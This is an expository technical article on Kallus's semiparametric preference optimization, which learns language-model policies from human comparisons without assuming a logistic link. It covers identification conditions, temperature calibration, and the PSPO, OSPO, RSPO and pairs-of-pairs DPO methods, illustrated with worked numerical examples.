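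The derivation requires the same β* for every prompt, which an average budget provides. If each prompt had its own budget, β* and therefore Ψ would vary with the prompt, and t alone would no longer determine the choice probability.

Kallus states the result (his Proposition 1) under realizability, the assumption that the best policy is among those the developer searches. He later explains that the choice probabilities have the single-index form even without this assumption. With it, one of the policies in the search has the true index, so the developer can skip fitting a reward and look for a policy whose index, passed through some increasing curve, reproduces people's choices. Direct preference optimization does this with a logistic curve. If the curve is not fixed in advance, the best policy is sure to fit the choices, but other policies in the search may fit them equally well.

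### Setting the temperature on held-out prompts

When the link is unknown, choices do not determine the scale of the index, so a learned policy may be too far from the reference or too close to it. In the three-response example, a method could return (0.016, 0.117, 0.867), whose index is twice that of the best policy. This policy fits the choices perfectly with a flatter link, but its divergence of 0.658 exceeds the budget of 0.266.

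Kallus corrects the scale after training. The learned policy π_θ supplies an implicit reward h, which stays fixed from then on. For each candidate β, the closed form turns h into a policy:

π_β(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(h(x, y)/β)

The developer averages the divergence of π_β from the reference over prompts kept out of training, and picks the β whose average is closest to κ. The search is easy because the divergence falls as β rises. In the example, β = 1 gives 0.658, which is too high, and β = 4 gives 0.078, which is too low. The search ends at β = 2, which gives 0.266 and recovers the policy (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). Kallus proves that the error this step adds to the policy shrinks as the number of prompts grows. He also expects the training prompts to work well enough in practice, because the step uses only prompts and not people's comparisons.

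The prompts must resemble those the developer set the budget for. A β that meets the budget on short factual questions could exceed it on requests for stories, because the average depends on how common each kind of prompt is.

The formula can't be normalised directly for a language model, which has far too many possible responses. For KL, π_β is proportional to π_ref^(1−1/β) · π_θ^(1/β), a weighted geometric mixture of the reference and the learned policy. Kallus approximates this mixture one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the sampler adds the two models' scores for the next token, weighting the reference by 1 − 1/β and the learned policy by 1/β, and draws a token from the result. In his experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, he generated responses to 64 prompts this way and used them to estimate the divergence.

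The approximation can fail because it normalises after every token instead of once for the whole response. Suppose a response starts with token A or token B, and the reference and the learned policy both give each a probability of 50%. After A, the reference splits evenly between a good ending and a bad one, while the learned policy gives the good one 90%. After B, only one ending is possible. With β = 0.5, the exact formula gives A a probability of 62%, because A can lead to the good ending. The token-by-token method gives A only 50%, because the two models agree on the first token. Kallus expects the approximation to be good when the learned policy stays close to the reference.

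Rescaling can also produce a policy outside the set the developer searched. To avoid this, Kallus suggests searching only policies whose divergence is close to κ. The developer must then estimate the divergence accurately for every policy in the search, whereas rescaling afterwards requires accurate estimates for only one learned policy at different values of β.

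## When comparisons fix the policy but not the reward

When the link is unknown, comparisons determine the index only up to an increasing transformation, but only rescaling the index leaves the best policy within a budget unchanged. A policy can therefore fit every choice without being the best one. Kallus has to assume that this does not happen, and he proves that the assumption holds if people can compare enough sets of three responses to the same prompt.

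### Two responses per prompt

Suppose half of a model's users ask for a recipe and half for a poem. Each prompt has two possible responses, which the reference policy produces equally often. The better recipe wins 70% of its comparisons and the better poem wins 80%.

The gap between two responses is the difference in their rewards. The same link applies to both prompts, so the poem gap must be larger than the recipe gap. A recipe gap of 1 and a poem gap of 2 fit the percentages if the link gives 70% at 1 and 80% at 2. Gaps of 1 and 10 fit equally well if the link gives 70% at 1 but reaches 80% only at 10. Replacing the first pair of gaps with the second preserves their order but not their ratio, so it is an increasing transformation but not a change of scale.

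With an even reference policy and KL divergence, the best policy gives the better response a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−gap/β)). The table shows the best policy for each pair of gaps when the budget is 0.219.

| Recipe gap | Poem gap | β | Probability of better recipe | Probability of better poem | Divergence for recipes | Divergence for poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.111 | 0.328 |
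| 1 | 10 | 3.94 | 0.563 | 0.927 | 0.008 | 0.431 |

If the true gaps are 1 and 2, a developer who assumes 1 and 10 uses almost the whole budget on poems. The average reward is then 0.038 lower than it could be, which is about 8% of the best policy's gain over the reference.

If users asked only for recipes, or only for poems, the budget alone would determine the policy. When they ask for both, the developer has to divide the budget, and the best division depends on the ratio of the poem gap to the recipe gap. The percentages show only that this ratio is above 1. If the gaps are almost equal, the best policy gives the better response a probability of about 0.818 at both prompts. If the poem gap is far larger, it gives the better recipe a probability just over 0.5 and the better poem 0.930. More votes on the same two pairs would not narrow this range.

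### Adding a third response

Now suppose the poem prompt has a third possible response, a middling poem. The best poem beats the middling one 70% of the time, and the middling one beats the worst 70% of the time. The best poem still beats the worst 80% of the time.

With a strictly increasing link, each percentage corresponds to only one reward gap. The gap between the worst and middling poems and the gap between the middling and best poems therefore both equal the recipe gap. The full poem gap is their sum, or twice the recipe gap, so the recipe and poem gaps can no longer be 1 and 10. If the reference policy rarely produces the middling poem, the best policy's probabilities stay close to 0.731 for the better recipe and 0.881 for the best poem.

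The developer does not need to know the link for this reasoning to work. A logistic link would be wrong here, since two steps of 70% would then combine to give 84.5%.

A middle response will rarely split a gap so neatly. If the middling poem beat the worst one only 65% of the time, the step between them would be smaller than the recipe gap, and the poem gap would be between one and two times the recipe gap. The best policy would then lie between (0.818, 0.818) and (0.731, 0.881), still a much narrower range than before.

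The third response helps only if the link always gives a larger gap a higher win rate. If gaps of 1 and 5 could both produce a win rate of 70%, the two steps could be 5 each, and a poem gap of 10 would again fit the data.

### The assumption

Let t* be the index of the best policy and Ψ* the curve that turns it into choice probabilities. Let t be the index of some other policy in the search. This policy explains the choices perfectly if some non-decreasing curve Ψ satisfies Ψ(t) = Ψ*(t*) for every comparison. When Ψ* is strictly increasing, we can undo it on both sides, which gives

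t* = m(t)

Here m applies Ψ and then the inverse of Ψ*, so a larger input never gives a smaller output. In the two-response example, if the true gaps are 1 and 2, m maps 1 to 1 and 10 to 2.

Kallus's Assumption 4 concerns every policy in the search for which such an m exists. It says that there must then be a number a ≥ 0 and a prompt-wise shift b(x) for which

h*(x, y) = a · h(x, y) + b(x)

where h* and h are the implicit rewards of the best policy and the other policy. In Kallus's phrase, observational equivalence implies policy equivalence. If a were zero, h* would be the same for all responses to a prompt, and the best policy would be the reference policy itself. A budget that constrains the policy rules this out, so a is positive. Adjusting the temperature to meet the budget then turns the other policy into the best one.

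Assumption 4 is weaker than the one econometricians need to estimate utility coefficients, which is that only the true coefficients can explain the choices.

### Why the transformation must be a straight line

Kallus's Theorem 3 gives a condition under which Assumption 4 holds. For each policy in the search, let M be the largest absolute value that its index reaches. Consider any numbers u and v such that u and u + v both lie between −M and M and |v| < δ, where δ > 0 is the same for all policies. For every such u and v, the condition requires some prompt to have three responses y₁, y₂ and y₃ for which the index is u between y₁ and y₂, and v between y₂ and y₃. All three pairs must be among those that people could be asked to compare.

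To prove the theorem, take a policy with t* = m(t). An index is a difference between two implicit rewards, so the index between y₁ and y₃ is the sum of the indices for the two steps, u + v. The same is true of t*, and therefore

m(u) + m(v) = t*(y₁, y₂) + t*(y₂, y₃) = t*(y₁, y₃) = m(u + v)

Setting u and v to zero shows that m(0) = 0.

So far v has to be small. For a larger v, we can split it into N equal parts, each smaller than δ, and add them to u one at a time. Each part adds m(v/N), so m(u + v) = m(u) + N · m(v/N). Starting from zero gives m(v) = N · m(v/N), so m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v) for all u and v in the range.

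This is Cauchy's functional equation, and Kallus cites the standard result that its non-decreasing solutions are straight lines. Let d be a positive number below M, and let a = m(d)/d. Since N steps of d/N add up to d, m(d/N) must be m(d)/N. Adding k of these steps gives m(kd/N) = a · kd/N, so m lies on a straight line at every fraction of d. These fractions are so closely spaced that a function that never decreases must also stay on the line between them. So m(r) = a · r throughout the range, and a cannot be negative. If m were allowed to decrease, the equation would also have solutions that are not straight lines.

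The indices therefore satisfy t* = a · t. To return to implicit rewards, choose one response y₀ at each prompt. Kallus assumes that people could compare it with every other response the reference policy can produce, which gives

h*(x, y) − h*(x, y₀) = a · [h(x, y) − h(x, y₀)]

Setting b(x) = h*(x, y₀) − a · h(x, y₀) turns this into the equation in Assumption 4.

When every prompt has only two responses, we have no sums to compare. We learn only that m(−u) = −m(u), because swapping the two responses changes the sign of both indices.

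The result holds with an unknown shift at each prompt, an unknown scale, an unknown link and unidentified network parameters, but not with an arbitrary unknown index. Kallus says that the true index is generally not identifiable, but under Assumption 4 only its scale remains unknown. The reward is therefore unidentified only in a limited sense, since the comparisons also determine the ratio between any two reward differences.

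### Earlier work on utility differences

The argument is older than preference learning. In the 1950s most economists were ordinalists, who held that choices reveal how a person ranks the options but not how much better one is than another. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) describe the philosopher Patrick Suppes as opposing this prevailing view.

Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, started from direct judgments about differences in utility. For example, a housewife with a toaster and a floor waxer may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender, and her choice shows which trade is the bigger improvement. They proved that if such judgments satisfy certain axioms, a utility function exists and is unique up to a positive multiplier and an added constant. One axiom requires a midpoint between any two options,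 so that one can halve a difference repeatedly and use the pieces to measure other differences.

The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak replaced these judgments with choice probabilities. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, call u a utility function if

P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d)

where P(a, b) is the probability of choosing a over b. This is the model with an unknown, strictly increasing link. It implies what they call the quadruple condition: if a beats b at least as often as c beats d, then a beats c at least as often as b beats d. The condition follows from moving u(b) and u(c) to opposite sides of the inequality.

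If the options form a continuum in a suitable sense, the quadruple condition is also enough for a utility function to exist. The economist Gerard Debreu (1958) proved a similar result in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*. According to Davidson and Marschak, he assumed that if one option beats option *a* with probability above *q* and another beats it with probability below *q*, then some option beats it with probability exactly *q*. He also assumed that P(x, z) varies continuously with P(x, y) and P(y, z). Under either set of conditions, the utility function is unique up to a positive multiplier and an added constant.

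Theorem 3 corresponds to the uniqueness part of these results, since Kallus assumes that a reward exists. It differs in that each prompt has its own constant, although all prompts share one multiplier.

Davidson and Marschak excluded choices that people always or never make. Everyone prefers six cents to five and a large sum to nothing, so without this exclusion their definition would make the two differences in utility equal.

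### Finite sets of responses

Theorem 3 requires triples for every combination of u and v in a continuous range. Kallus allows prompts to vary continuously but assumes a finite set of responses. Real prompts are finite strings of text, so there are only countably many possible triples. These cannot cover a continuous range, so text never meets the condition exactly.

Finitely many comparisons can determine the ratios between reward gaps only if some win percentages are exactly equal. If all the percentages differ, they give only the order of the gaps by size, and a small enough change to any reward preserves that order. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) studies this problem for a finite list of objects ranked from worst to best. If the list has n gaps between neighbours, determining them up to a common multiplier takes at least n − 1 independent equalities. Such ties would be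 rare in real data.

Davidson and Marschak consider three options. Suppose the best option beats the worst more often than it beats the middle one, and beats the middle one more often than the middle one beats the worst. Set the utility of the best to 1 and that of the worst to 0. They say that the middle option can then have any utility from 0 to 1, but their own inequalities allow at most 1/2, because the utility gap between the best and the middle must be at least as large as the gap between the middle and the worst.

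This still leaves the reward very uncertain, but the policy varies much less. With a uniform reference policy and a budget of 0.266, moving the middle utility from 0 to 1/2 changes the policy from (0.154, 0.154, 0.691) to (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), listed from worst response to best. Using the policy for one of these utilities when the other is true loses about 7% of the possible gain over the reference policy.

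Extra responses narrow the range further. Suppose a prompt has eleven responses, and each beats the next one down equally often. They form a ruler with ten equal steps. We can measure any gap at another prompt to within one step by comparing it with one step, two steps and so on, as long as the gap is no longer than the ruler. Suppes and Winet make a similar point about their example, whose six appliances are too few to satisfy the axioms. They expect that adding more appliances would bring the example closer to satisfying them.

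Measuring in smaller steps takes many more votes, because small steps have win rates close to 50%. Telling a step with a 52% win rate from one with a 53% win rate takes roughly 20,000 votes on each.

### Missing comparisons

Kallus considers Assumption 4 quite weak, partly because a language model has so many possible responses. But the responses also have to appear in comparisons. If developers draw both responses in each comparison independently from the reference policy, every pair that the policy can produce has some chance of appearing, which meets the coverage part of the theorem's condition. The dataset may still contain no triples. In his language model experiment, Kallus drew two responses for each of 5,000 prompts, so each prompt had only one comparison.

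In such a dataset, the network has to get from similar prompts the information that triples would otherwise provide. It must learn how A compares with B from one prompt and how B compares with C from another, then apply both to a third. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it does not show how well a network does this.

Three responses to every prompt are not always enough either. Suppose three recipes have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and three poems have rewards of 0, 5 and 10. Poem rewards of 0, 15 and 30 would fit the same choices, because every poem gap would still be larger than every recipe gap and the two smaller poem gaps would still be equal. The choices therefore don't determine how many times larger the poem gaps are than the recipe gaps. To find that ratio, developers would need a prompt whose responses divide a large gap into steps as small as those between the recipes.

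### Flexible policy classes

Assumption 4 applies to every policy in the class being searched, so it becomes harder to satisfy as the class grows. Realizability becomes easier to satisfy, because a larger class is more likely to contain the best policy. A developer who enlarges the class to include the best policy may therefore also add worse policies that explain the choices equally well.

A very flexible class also violates the condition in Theorem 3, because it includes policies such as one that treats every response as either good or bad. That policy's index takes only three values, one for equal responses and one for each order of a good and a bad response, so it cannot supply triples for every u and v. The policy causes no problem if the true index takes many values, since no function of its three values can reproduce them. The additivity argument also works from the true index to its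 rivals, so it should be enough for the true index to meet the condition.

Kallus describes another kind of class that satisfies Assumption 4, even with only two responses per prompt. All the indices in it have the same distribution apart from scale, and no single value has positive probability. If two such indices are rescaled so that their distributions match, an increasing transformation from one to the other keeps every comparison at the same percentile, so it has to leave the values unchanged. The class can otherwise be very flexible.

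This restriction would solve the recipe and poem problem for a large collection of prompts, but the developer would have to know how reward differences are distributed. That replaces an assumption about noise in people's choices with one about the rewards themselves. If the new assumption is wrong, the policy class does not contain the best policy.

### Policies that fit almost perfectly

Assumption 4 covers only policies that explain the choices perfectly. The search could still contain policies that fit almost perfectly and are far from the best one, and a finite dataset may not be able to rule them out. Kallus's Assumption 5 excludes this possibility. It requires a constant c > 0 for which every policy in the search satisfies

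min over all functions f of ‖t* − f(t)‖ ≥ c · min over all α and γ of ‖t* − (α + γt)‖

where ‖·‖ is the root-mean-square size over comparisons. The left side is the smallest error one can make when predicting the true index from the policy's index with any curve. The right side is c times the smallest error with a straight line. Curves include straight lines, so c cannot exceed 1.

Suppose the best curve leaves 1% of the variance in the true index unexplained and the best line leaves 16%. The errors are then 0.1 and 0.4 standard deviations, so c can be at most 0.25. Suppose instead that each prompt has two responses, the true index is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the policy's index is its cube. Taking the cube root recovers the true index exactly, so the left side is zero. The best line still leaves 16% of the variance unexplained, so no positive c works.

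Given the coverage condition, Assumption 5 implies Assumption 4. If a non-decreasing function of a policy's index recovers the true index perfectly, the left side is zero, so a straight line must recover it too. The constant extends this to imperfect fits, so if a non-decreasing function predicts the true index almost perfectly, a straight line must as well. Kallus needs this to show how quickly one of his methods learns as the data grow. The line can slope downwards, which means the policy ranks responses in reverse. He corrects the sign afterwards by checking it against people's choices.

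Developers cannot check Assumption 5 directly because it involves the unknown true index. It is also too strong when applied literally to text. A neural network will usually give every comparison a slightly different index. Since f can be any function, it could then act as a lookup table that returns the true index for each comparison, making the left side zero for almost any network. The assumption is more plausible when prompts vary continuously and many comparisons share the same index value. For text, one could restrict f to smooth curves, but Kallus's proofs use the unrestricted version.

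## Three ways to learn the policy without assuming a link

The logistic link appears at only one point in the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO). Kallus replaces it in three ways, each a version of semiparametric preference optimization (SPO). Profiled SPO (PSPO) fits the best increasing curve for each policy. Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO) estimates choice probabilities by regression. Ranking SPO (RSPO) uses only the order of the index values, without estimating a curve.

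### Where the link enters DPO

For each comparison, let the winner's lead, s, be its implicit reward minus the loser's. The lead is positive if the policy, relative to the reference, favours the response that people chose. For the best policy, β times the lead equals the difference in reward, so the observed choice had probability F(βs). DPO searches for the policy that makes all the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

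−Σ log F(βsᵢ), where F is the logistic link

The lead follows from the formula for the best policy and doesn't depend on the link. DPO's only assumption about noise in people's choices is the logistic formula for F.

The link determines how much each comparison counts in training. Each comparison trains the policy to raise the winner's log-probability and lower the loser's, with a weight of βF′(βs)/F(βs), where s is the winner's lead and F′ is the slope of the link F. With the logistic link and β = 1, the weight is 0.73 for a lead of −1 and almost 1 for a lead of −10, so worse mistakes get more weight. With the Cauchy link, the weight falls from 0.64 to 0.10 over the same range. Extreme noise is common under that link, so a very surprising choice is weaker evidence that the policy is wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without any such weights can make a language model degenerate.

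They recommend starting from the model that generated the responses and using it as the reference policy. Public datasets often contain responses from a model the developer can't obtain. In that case, they first train a reference policy on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the missing model.

To drop the logistic formula, Kallus keeps the index and treats the curve that turns it into probabilities as unknown. Number the two responses in each comparison at random, and let t be the first response's implicit reward minus the second's. Let z be 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. The average log-likelihood of the data is then

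(1/n) Σ [zᵢ log Ψ(tᵢ) + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − Ψ(tᵢ))]

DPO fixes Ψ as a logistic curve and changes only the policy. PSPO and OSPO change both.

### PSPO: the best increasing curve

For each policy, PSPO finds the increasing curve that maximizes the log-likelihood, and then it chooses the policy with the highest resulting log-likelihood. Statisticians call this profiling, which gives the method its name. Kallus traces the approach to the economist Stephen Cosslett, who in 1983 estimated binary choice models by maximum likelihood without specifying the distribution of the noise.

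Finding the best increasing curve for one policy is easy. Take six comparisons, sorted by their index:

| Index | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | loses | loses | wins | loses | wins | wins |
| Fitted probability of a win | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The pool adjacent violators algorithm starts by treating each outcome as its own estimate, 0 for a loss and 1 for a win. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average, and keeps merging neighbours until the estimates never decrease. Here it merges only the win at −0.2 and the loss at 0.3, which both get an estimate of 0.5. This is called isotonic regression, and it gives the increasing curve with the highest likelihood. The total log-likelihood is 2 · log 0.5, or −1.39.

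Another policy might order the same six comparisons as loss, win, loss, loss, win, win. The algorithm would merge the second, third and fourth into a block with a fitted win probability of one third, giving a log-likelihood of −1.91. PSPO would choose the first policy because its index separates wins from losses better.

With unlimited data, no policy can beat the best one by this measure. For example, suppose a policy gives the same index to two equally common kinds of comparison, and the first response wins 90% of one kind and 50% of the other. Any curve must then assign both kinds the same probability, and the best choice is 70%. This gives an average log-likelihood of −0.611, compared with −0.509 for separate predictions of 90% and 50%. A policy can match the best one only if an increasing curve turns its index into the correct probability for every comparison. Assumption 4 then ensures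 that rescaling its index gives the best policy.

The hard part is searching over policies, because the fitted probabilities depend only on the order of the index values. Most small changes to the policy therefore have no effect on the log-likelihood. In the table, raising the third index from −0.2 to 0.29 changes nothing, but raising it to 0.31 puts every loss below every win, and the log-likelihood jumps from −1.39 to 0. Kallus describes this loss surface as rough. Gradients provide little guidance for the search.

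In practice, he alternates between the curve and the policy:

1. Compute the index of every comparison under the current policy.
2. Fit an increasing curve by isotonic regression.
3. Hold that curve fixed, interpolate between its points, and keep its probabilities away from 0 and 1.
4. Take several gradient steps on the policy, using the fixed curve in place of the logistic one.
5. Return to the first step.

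Interpolation gives the curve a slope in some places, but the merged blocks stay flat. In the table, the curve is flat between the two comparisons that are in the wrong order, which is where a gradient is most needed to swap them.

Yamasaki's sports-rating method alternates in much the same way, and it guarantees that the training error improves with each round. That guarantee does not apply to PSPO's practical version, which follows noisy gradients from small batches and alters the fitted curve. The flat stretches are useful in Yamasaki's setting because they make his method likely to predict an exact tie when the data are insufficient to rank two players.

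Another problem is that PSPO and OSPO cannot start learning from the reference policy. Every implicit reward is zero there, so every comparison has an index of zero and the fitted curve is flat. DPO can still learn because the logistic curve has a slope at zero. In his simulated experiment, Kallus runs DPO briefly before starting either method. In his experiment with the language model Qwen3-0.6B, he mixes 5% of a logistic curve into both fitted curves to avoid flat gradients. Both methods therefore get some help from the logistic link in these experiments, although their theory does not need it.

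### OSPO: regression on the index

OSPO also estimates a curve for each policy, but does not require it to increase. For a policy with index t, it asks how often the first response wins when the index is close to u:

g(u) = P(z = 1 | t = u)

One way is to estimate g from the data and use the estimate in place of Ψ in the log-likelihood. Roger Klein and Richard Spady developed the econometric version in 1993. Kallus credits them with an estimator of utility coefficients that is as precise as possible when the link is unknown.

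His default estimate is kernel regression, a weighted average of outcomes that gives more weight to comparisons with a similar index. The average for each comparison excludes that comparison's own outcome, which could otherwise help predict itself. In the six-comparison example, with a bandwidth of 0.5, the estimate at 0.3 gives weights of 0.61 and 0.49 to the nearest comparisons on either side and less than 0.1 to each of the others. Both neighbours are wins, so the estimate is 93%, whereas isotonic regression gives 50%. Six comparisons are far too few for either estimate to be reliable. An advantage of kernel regression is that its estimate changes smoothly with the policy, which gives the search a gradient.

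The bandwidth is proportional to the standard deviation of the index, so doubling every index leaves the estimated probabilities unchanged. Developers can therefore set the scale of the index afterwards to meet the divergence budget.

### Why errors in the regression matter little

OSPO has to learn a curve that the developer needs only for learning the policy, and errors in that curve could distort the policy. Kallus proves that their effect is only second-order, meaning it depends on products of small errors rather than on the errors themselves.

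Among all predictions based on a given index, the true choice probability has the highest expected log-likelihood. Near this maximum, small errors lower the expected log-likelihood very little. If the true probability is 70%, predicting 80% lowers it by 0.028, while predicting 71% lowers it by only 0.00024, so an error one-tenth as large causes less than a hundredth of the reduction.

This is not enough by itself, because the log-likelihood a policy loses from a slightly wrong index also shrinks with the square of the index error. A regression error of 0.1 could therefore hide an index error of roughly the same size. The rest of the proof uses the fact that OSPO only compares policies with each other. If the regression makes nearly the same mistakes for two similar indices, most of their effect cancels in the comparison.

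Let e be the error in the learned index after the best rescaling. Let ζ be the size of the regression error, and Γ the rate at which that error changes as the index moves away from the true one. Leaving out the error from having a finite sample, the proof shows that

λe² ≤ C(Γζ + ζ²)e

for some positive constants λ and C. The left side is the least that an index error of e must cost in log-likelihood, and the right side is the most that regression errors can hide. Dividing by e gives e ≤ (C/λ)(Γζ + ζ²). If Γ and ζ are both 0.1, the bracket is 0.02, a fifth of the regression error. As the data grow, Γ and ζ both shrink, and their product shrinks faster than either. Statisticians call this insensitivity to errors in the curve orthogonality, which explains the word "orthogonalized" in OSPO's name.

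The argument depends on estimating the curve's slope as well as its height, and the slope is harder to estimate. For a link that is only barely smooth, the bound for kernel regression can be too weak to guarantee that the regression error is negligible. For smoother links, Kallus shows that the error becomes negligible if one fits a line or polynomial around each point instead of taking an average. His experiments used ordinary kernel regression.

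### Fixing the sign

OSPO's curve can slope downwards, so an index and its negative predict the choices equally well. If a policy ranks every response backwards, the regression fits a curve on which a higher index goes with fewer wins. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the best policy, (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), has an average reward of 1.575, while the reversed policy, (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), has an average reward of 0.425. Both policies have the same divergence, so the budget does not rule out the reversed one.

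Kallus uses comparisons outside the training data to determine the direction of the index, averaging t · z over them. The responses are numbered at random, so the index averages zero. The average of t · z is therefore positive if a higher index goes with more wins and negative if it goes with fewer. If it is negative, he reverses the index.

His bound on the chance of choosing the wrong sign is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, the bound is about 2% if the true index is always 1 or −1, people choose the better response 73% of the time, and the learned index is correct up to its sign. The actual chance would be far smaller because the bound is crude. But the check requires the learned index to already be close to the true one or its negative, so it can't fix a policy that ranks responses correctly for some prompts and backwards for others.

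### OSPO with a language model

Recomputing every index after each training step would take a lot of compute for a language model. Kallus instead stores the indices and outcomes of up to 4,096 recent comparisons and runs the regression on those. The gradient passes only through the index of the current comparison. Without this restriction, training could also change the policy to make the stored points easier to fit.

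The stored values come from earlier versions of the policy and are never updated. The indices usually grow as the policy moves away from the reference, so the memory mixes small values from early in training with larger recent ones, which can distort the estimated curve. His training runs were also short, with 100 batches of four comparisons each, so the memory held at most 400, and PSPO refitted its curve only every 50 steps. These experiments show that both methods can run on a language model, but give little evidence of how well either can learn a link at that scale.

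Kallus suggests a simpler version that he leaves to future work. A developer would first learn a rough policy, perhaps with PSPO, and estimate the link once from that policy's index. Training would then continue with this link fixed, as DPO does with the logistic link. This works only if the first policy is accurate enough to give a good estimate of the link.

### RSPO: ranking comparisons against each other

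RSPO follows the economist Aaron Han, who in 1987 proposed estimating choice models by maximum rank correlation. A comparison is won if its first response was preferred, and lost otherwise. RSPO looks for the policy that maximises the probability that a randomly drawn won comparison has a higher index than a randomly drawn lost one, counting ties as half. In machine learning, this probability is called the area under the curve, or AUC, and is a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups.

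The recipe and poem example, where the better response wins 70% and 80% of the time respectively, shows what this objective can learn. If we take one comparison of each kind and list the better response first in both, the better poem wins and the better recipe loses 24% of the time (0.8 × 0.3). The reverse happens 14% of the time (0.7 × 0.2), so giving the poem comparison the higher index is right more often.

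Checking each comparison separately could not reveal this, because any policy that favours both better responses agrees with 75% of the choices, whichever index is higher. Maximum-score estimation is based on this kind of check. It assumes less about the noise but learns mainly which response is better.

For any two comparisons whose first responses win with probabilities p and p′, the advantage of the correct order is

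p(1 − p′) − p′(1 − p) = p − p′

The objective is therefore highest when the index sorts comparisons by their choice probabilities. The true index does this under any increasing link, so RSPO needs neither the link nor an estimate of it. Reversing the sign of the index would reverse the order, so RSPO has no sign ambiguity.

Sorting relies on all prompts sharing the same link. If people judged poems much more erratically than recipes, a large difference between poems could produce a lower win rate than a small difference between recipes, and RSPO would put the two differences in the wrong order. Like PSPO, RSPO needs Assumption 4 to get from the order of the index values to their ratios. Kallus adds that rank-based estimates of utility coefficients are generally less precise than Klein and Spady's.

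### From ranking to pairs-of-pairs DPO

The AUC counts correctly ordered pairs, so, like PSPO's objective, it changes only when two comparisons swap places in the ranking. Gradient methods need a smoother version, which Kallus derives in three steps.

He first assumes that the link is symmetric, so that swapping two responses turns a 70% chance of winning into a 30% chance. This assumption would fail if, for example, people favoured whichever response they saw first. With a symmetric link, every comparison can be treated as a win with index s, by listing the winner first, or as a loss with index −s, by listing the loser first.

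Next, take comparison i as lost and comparison j as won. RSPO wants the won comparison to have the higher index, so it wants sⱼ > −sᵢ, or

sᵢ + sⱼ > 0

Finally, he replaces the count of pairs that meet this condition with a smooth logistic loss. The result is pairs-of-pairs DPO (PoP-DPO), shown here above DPO with β = 1:

PoP-DPO: Σᵢ Σⱼ log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ + sⱼ)))

DPO: Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−sᵢ))

The table shows the two losses on four comparisons. The weight measures how strongly the loss pushes to increase a lead. For PoP-DPO, the weight is the average push from pairing the comparison with each of the four, including itself.

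| Comparison | Winner's lead | DPO weight | PoP-DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| B | 3 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| C | 1 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| D | −2 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

The policy favours the chosen response in A, B and C, and the rejected one in D. Of the six pairs of comparisons, only C and D have a negative sum, −1, because the policy favours the rejected response in D more strongly than the chosen one in C. To correct this pair, the policy could raise C's lead above 2 or reduce its mistake on D to less than 1. It wouldn't have to reverse its preference on D, where the recorded choice may just have been unusual.

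DPO's weight for C depends only on C. If D's lead were 2 instead of −2, DPO would still give C a weight of 0.27, but PoP-DPO's weight for C would fall from 0.22 to 0.05. PoP-DPO effectively replaces DPO's single logistic curve with an average of several, each shifted by the lead of another comparison.

The extra terms add little computation, because most of it goes into running the language model to compute each lead. A batch of B comparisons gives B² terms, but B of them pair a comparison with itself and are ordinary DPO terms with the lead doubled. In the batches of four that Kallus used for the language model, these made up a quarter of all the terms.

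### What the logistic surrogate loses

Kallus proves that RSPO converges to the best policy when it maximises the AUC exactly. He states that this theorem does not apply to PoP-DPO, because the logistic loss changes the objective.

The change matters because PoP-DPO still prefers a particular shape for the index. Take again two comparisons with choice probabilities p and p′, and consider the cases where one is won and the other lost. The expected logistic loss is lowest when the difference between their indices is

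log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p′/(1 − p′))

With unlimited data and no restriction on the index, PoP-DPO's target is therefore an index equal to the log-odds of each choice, apart from the effect of pairing comparisons with themselves. DPO with β = 1 has the same target. The log-odds are a rescaling of the true index if the link is logistic, but not otherwise.

In the recipe and poem example, the log-odds are 0.85 for the recipes and 1.39 for the poems, a ratio of 1.64, but we saw from the middling poem that the true ratio is 2. No policy can produce all three poem log-odds, because the two 70% steps add up to 1.69, not 1.39. PoP-DPO therefore fits a compromise among the three, which may not have the right ratio.

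Kallus suggests connecting PoP-DPO to his theorem through known results on surrogate losses. If a policy's logistic loss exceeds the lowest possible by ε, its AUC is at most about √ε below the maximum, and the error in its index is at most about ε^(1/4). Ignoring constants, an excess loss of 0.0001 would allow an index error of up to 0.1.

That route works only if the excess loss can shrink to zero. The log-odds index has the lowest possible loss, but when the link is not logistic, Assumption 4 excludes it from the search because it would fit the choice probabilities exactly without being a rescaling of the true index. Every policy in the search therefore has some excess loss, however large the dataset. The bound does not show that PoP-DPO finds the best policy under an unknown link. In simulations, PoP-DPO performed worse as the link moved further from logistic, though it held up better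 than DPO when the departure was small.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a wider gap in the theory. Researchers understand well when minimising a convenient loss leads to the right answer in classification and ranking, including for the AUC, but have studied this much less for losses that train language models on preferences. The paper also analyses how DPO fails when no difference of scores can reproduce the log-odds, as with the three poems.

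### Other ways to avoid the link

Most variants of DPO change its loss, its penalty or its reference policy, but still assume a known link. Kallus cites two exceptions from 2025. One, by Qining Zhang and Lei Ying, handles unknown links in tasks with many steps. The other, by Erhan Xu and colleagues, is doubly robust, which means it still works if either its model of people's preferences or its reference policy is wrong, but not both.

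*Elicitation and Decision Geometry in Single-Index Bandits* (2026) applies a similar idea to contextual bandits, in which a learner repeatedly sees a situation, picks an action and observes the outcome. There are two actions. The average outcome of action a in situation x is g(βₐ · x), where βₐ is an unknown list of coefficients and g is an unknown link that both actions share. If g is increasing, the first action is better exactly when (β₁ − β₂) · x is positive. The method learns the direction of β₁ − β₂ without estimating g, or β₁ and β₂ separately.

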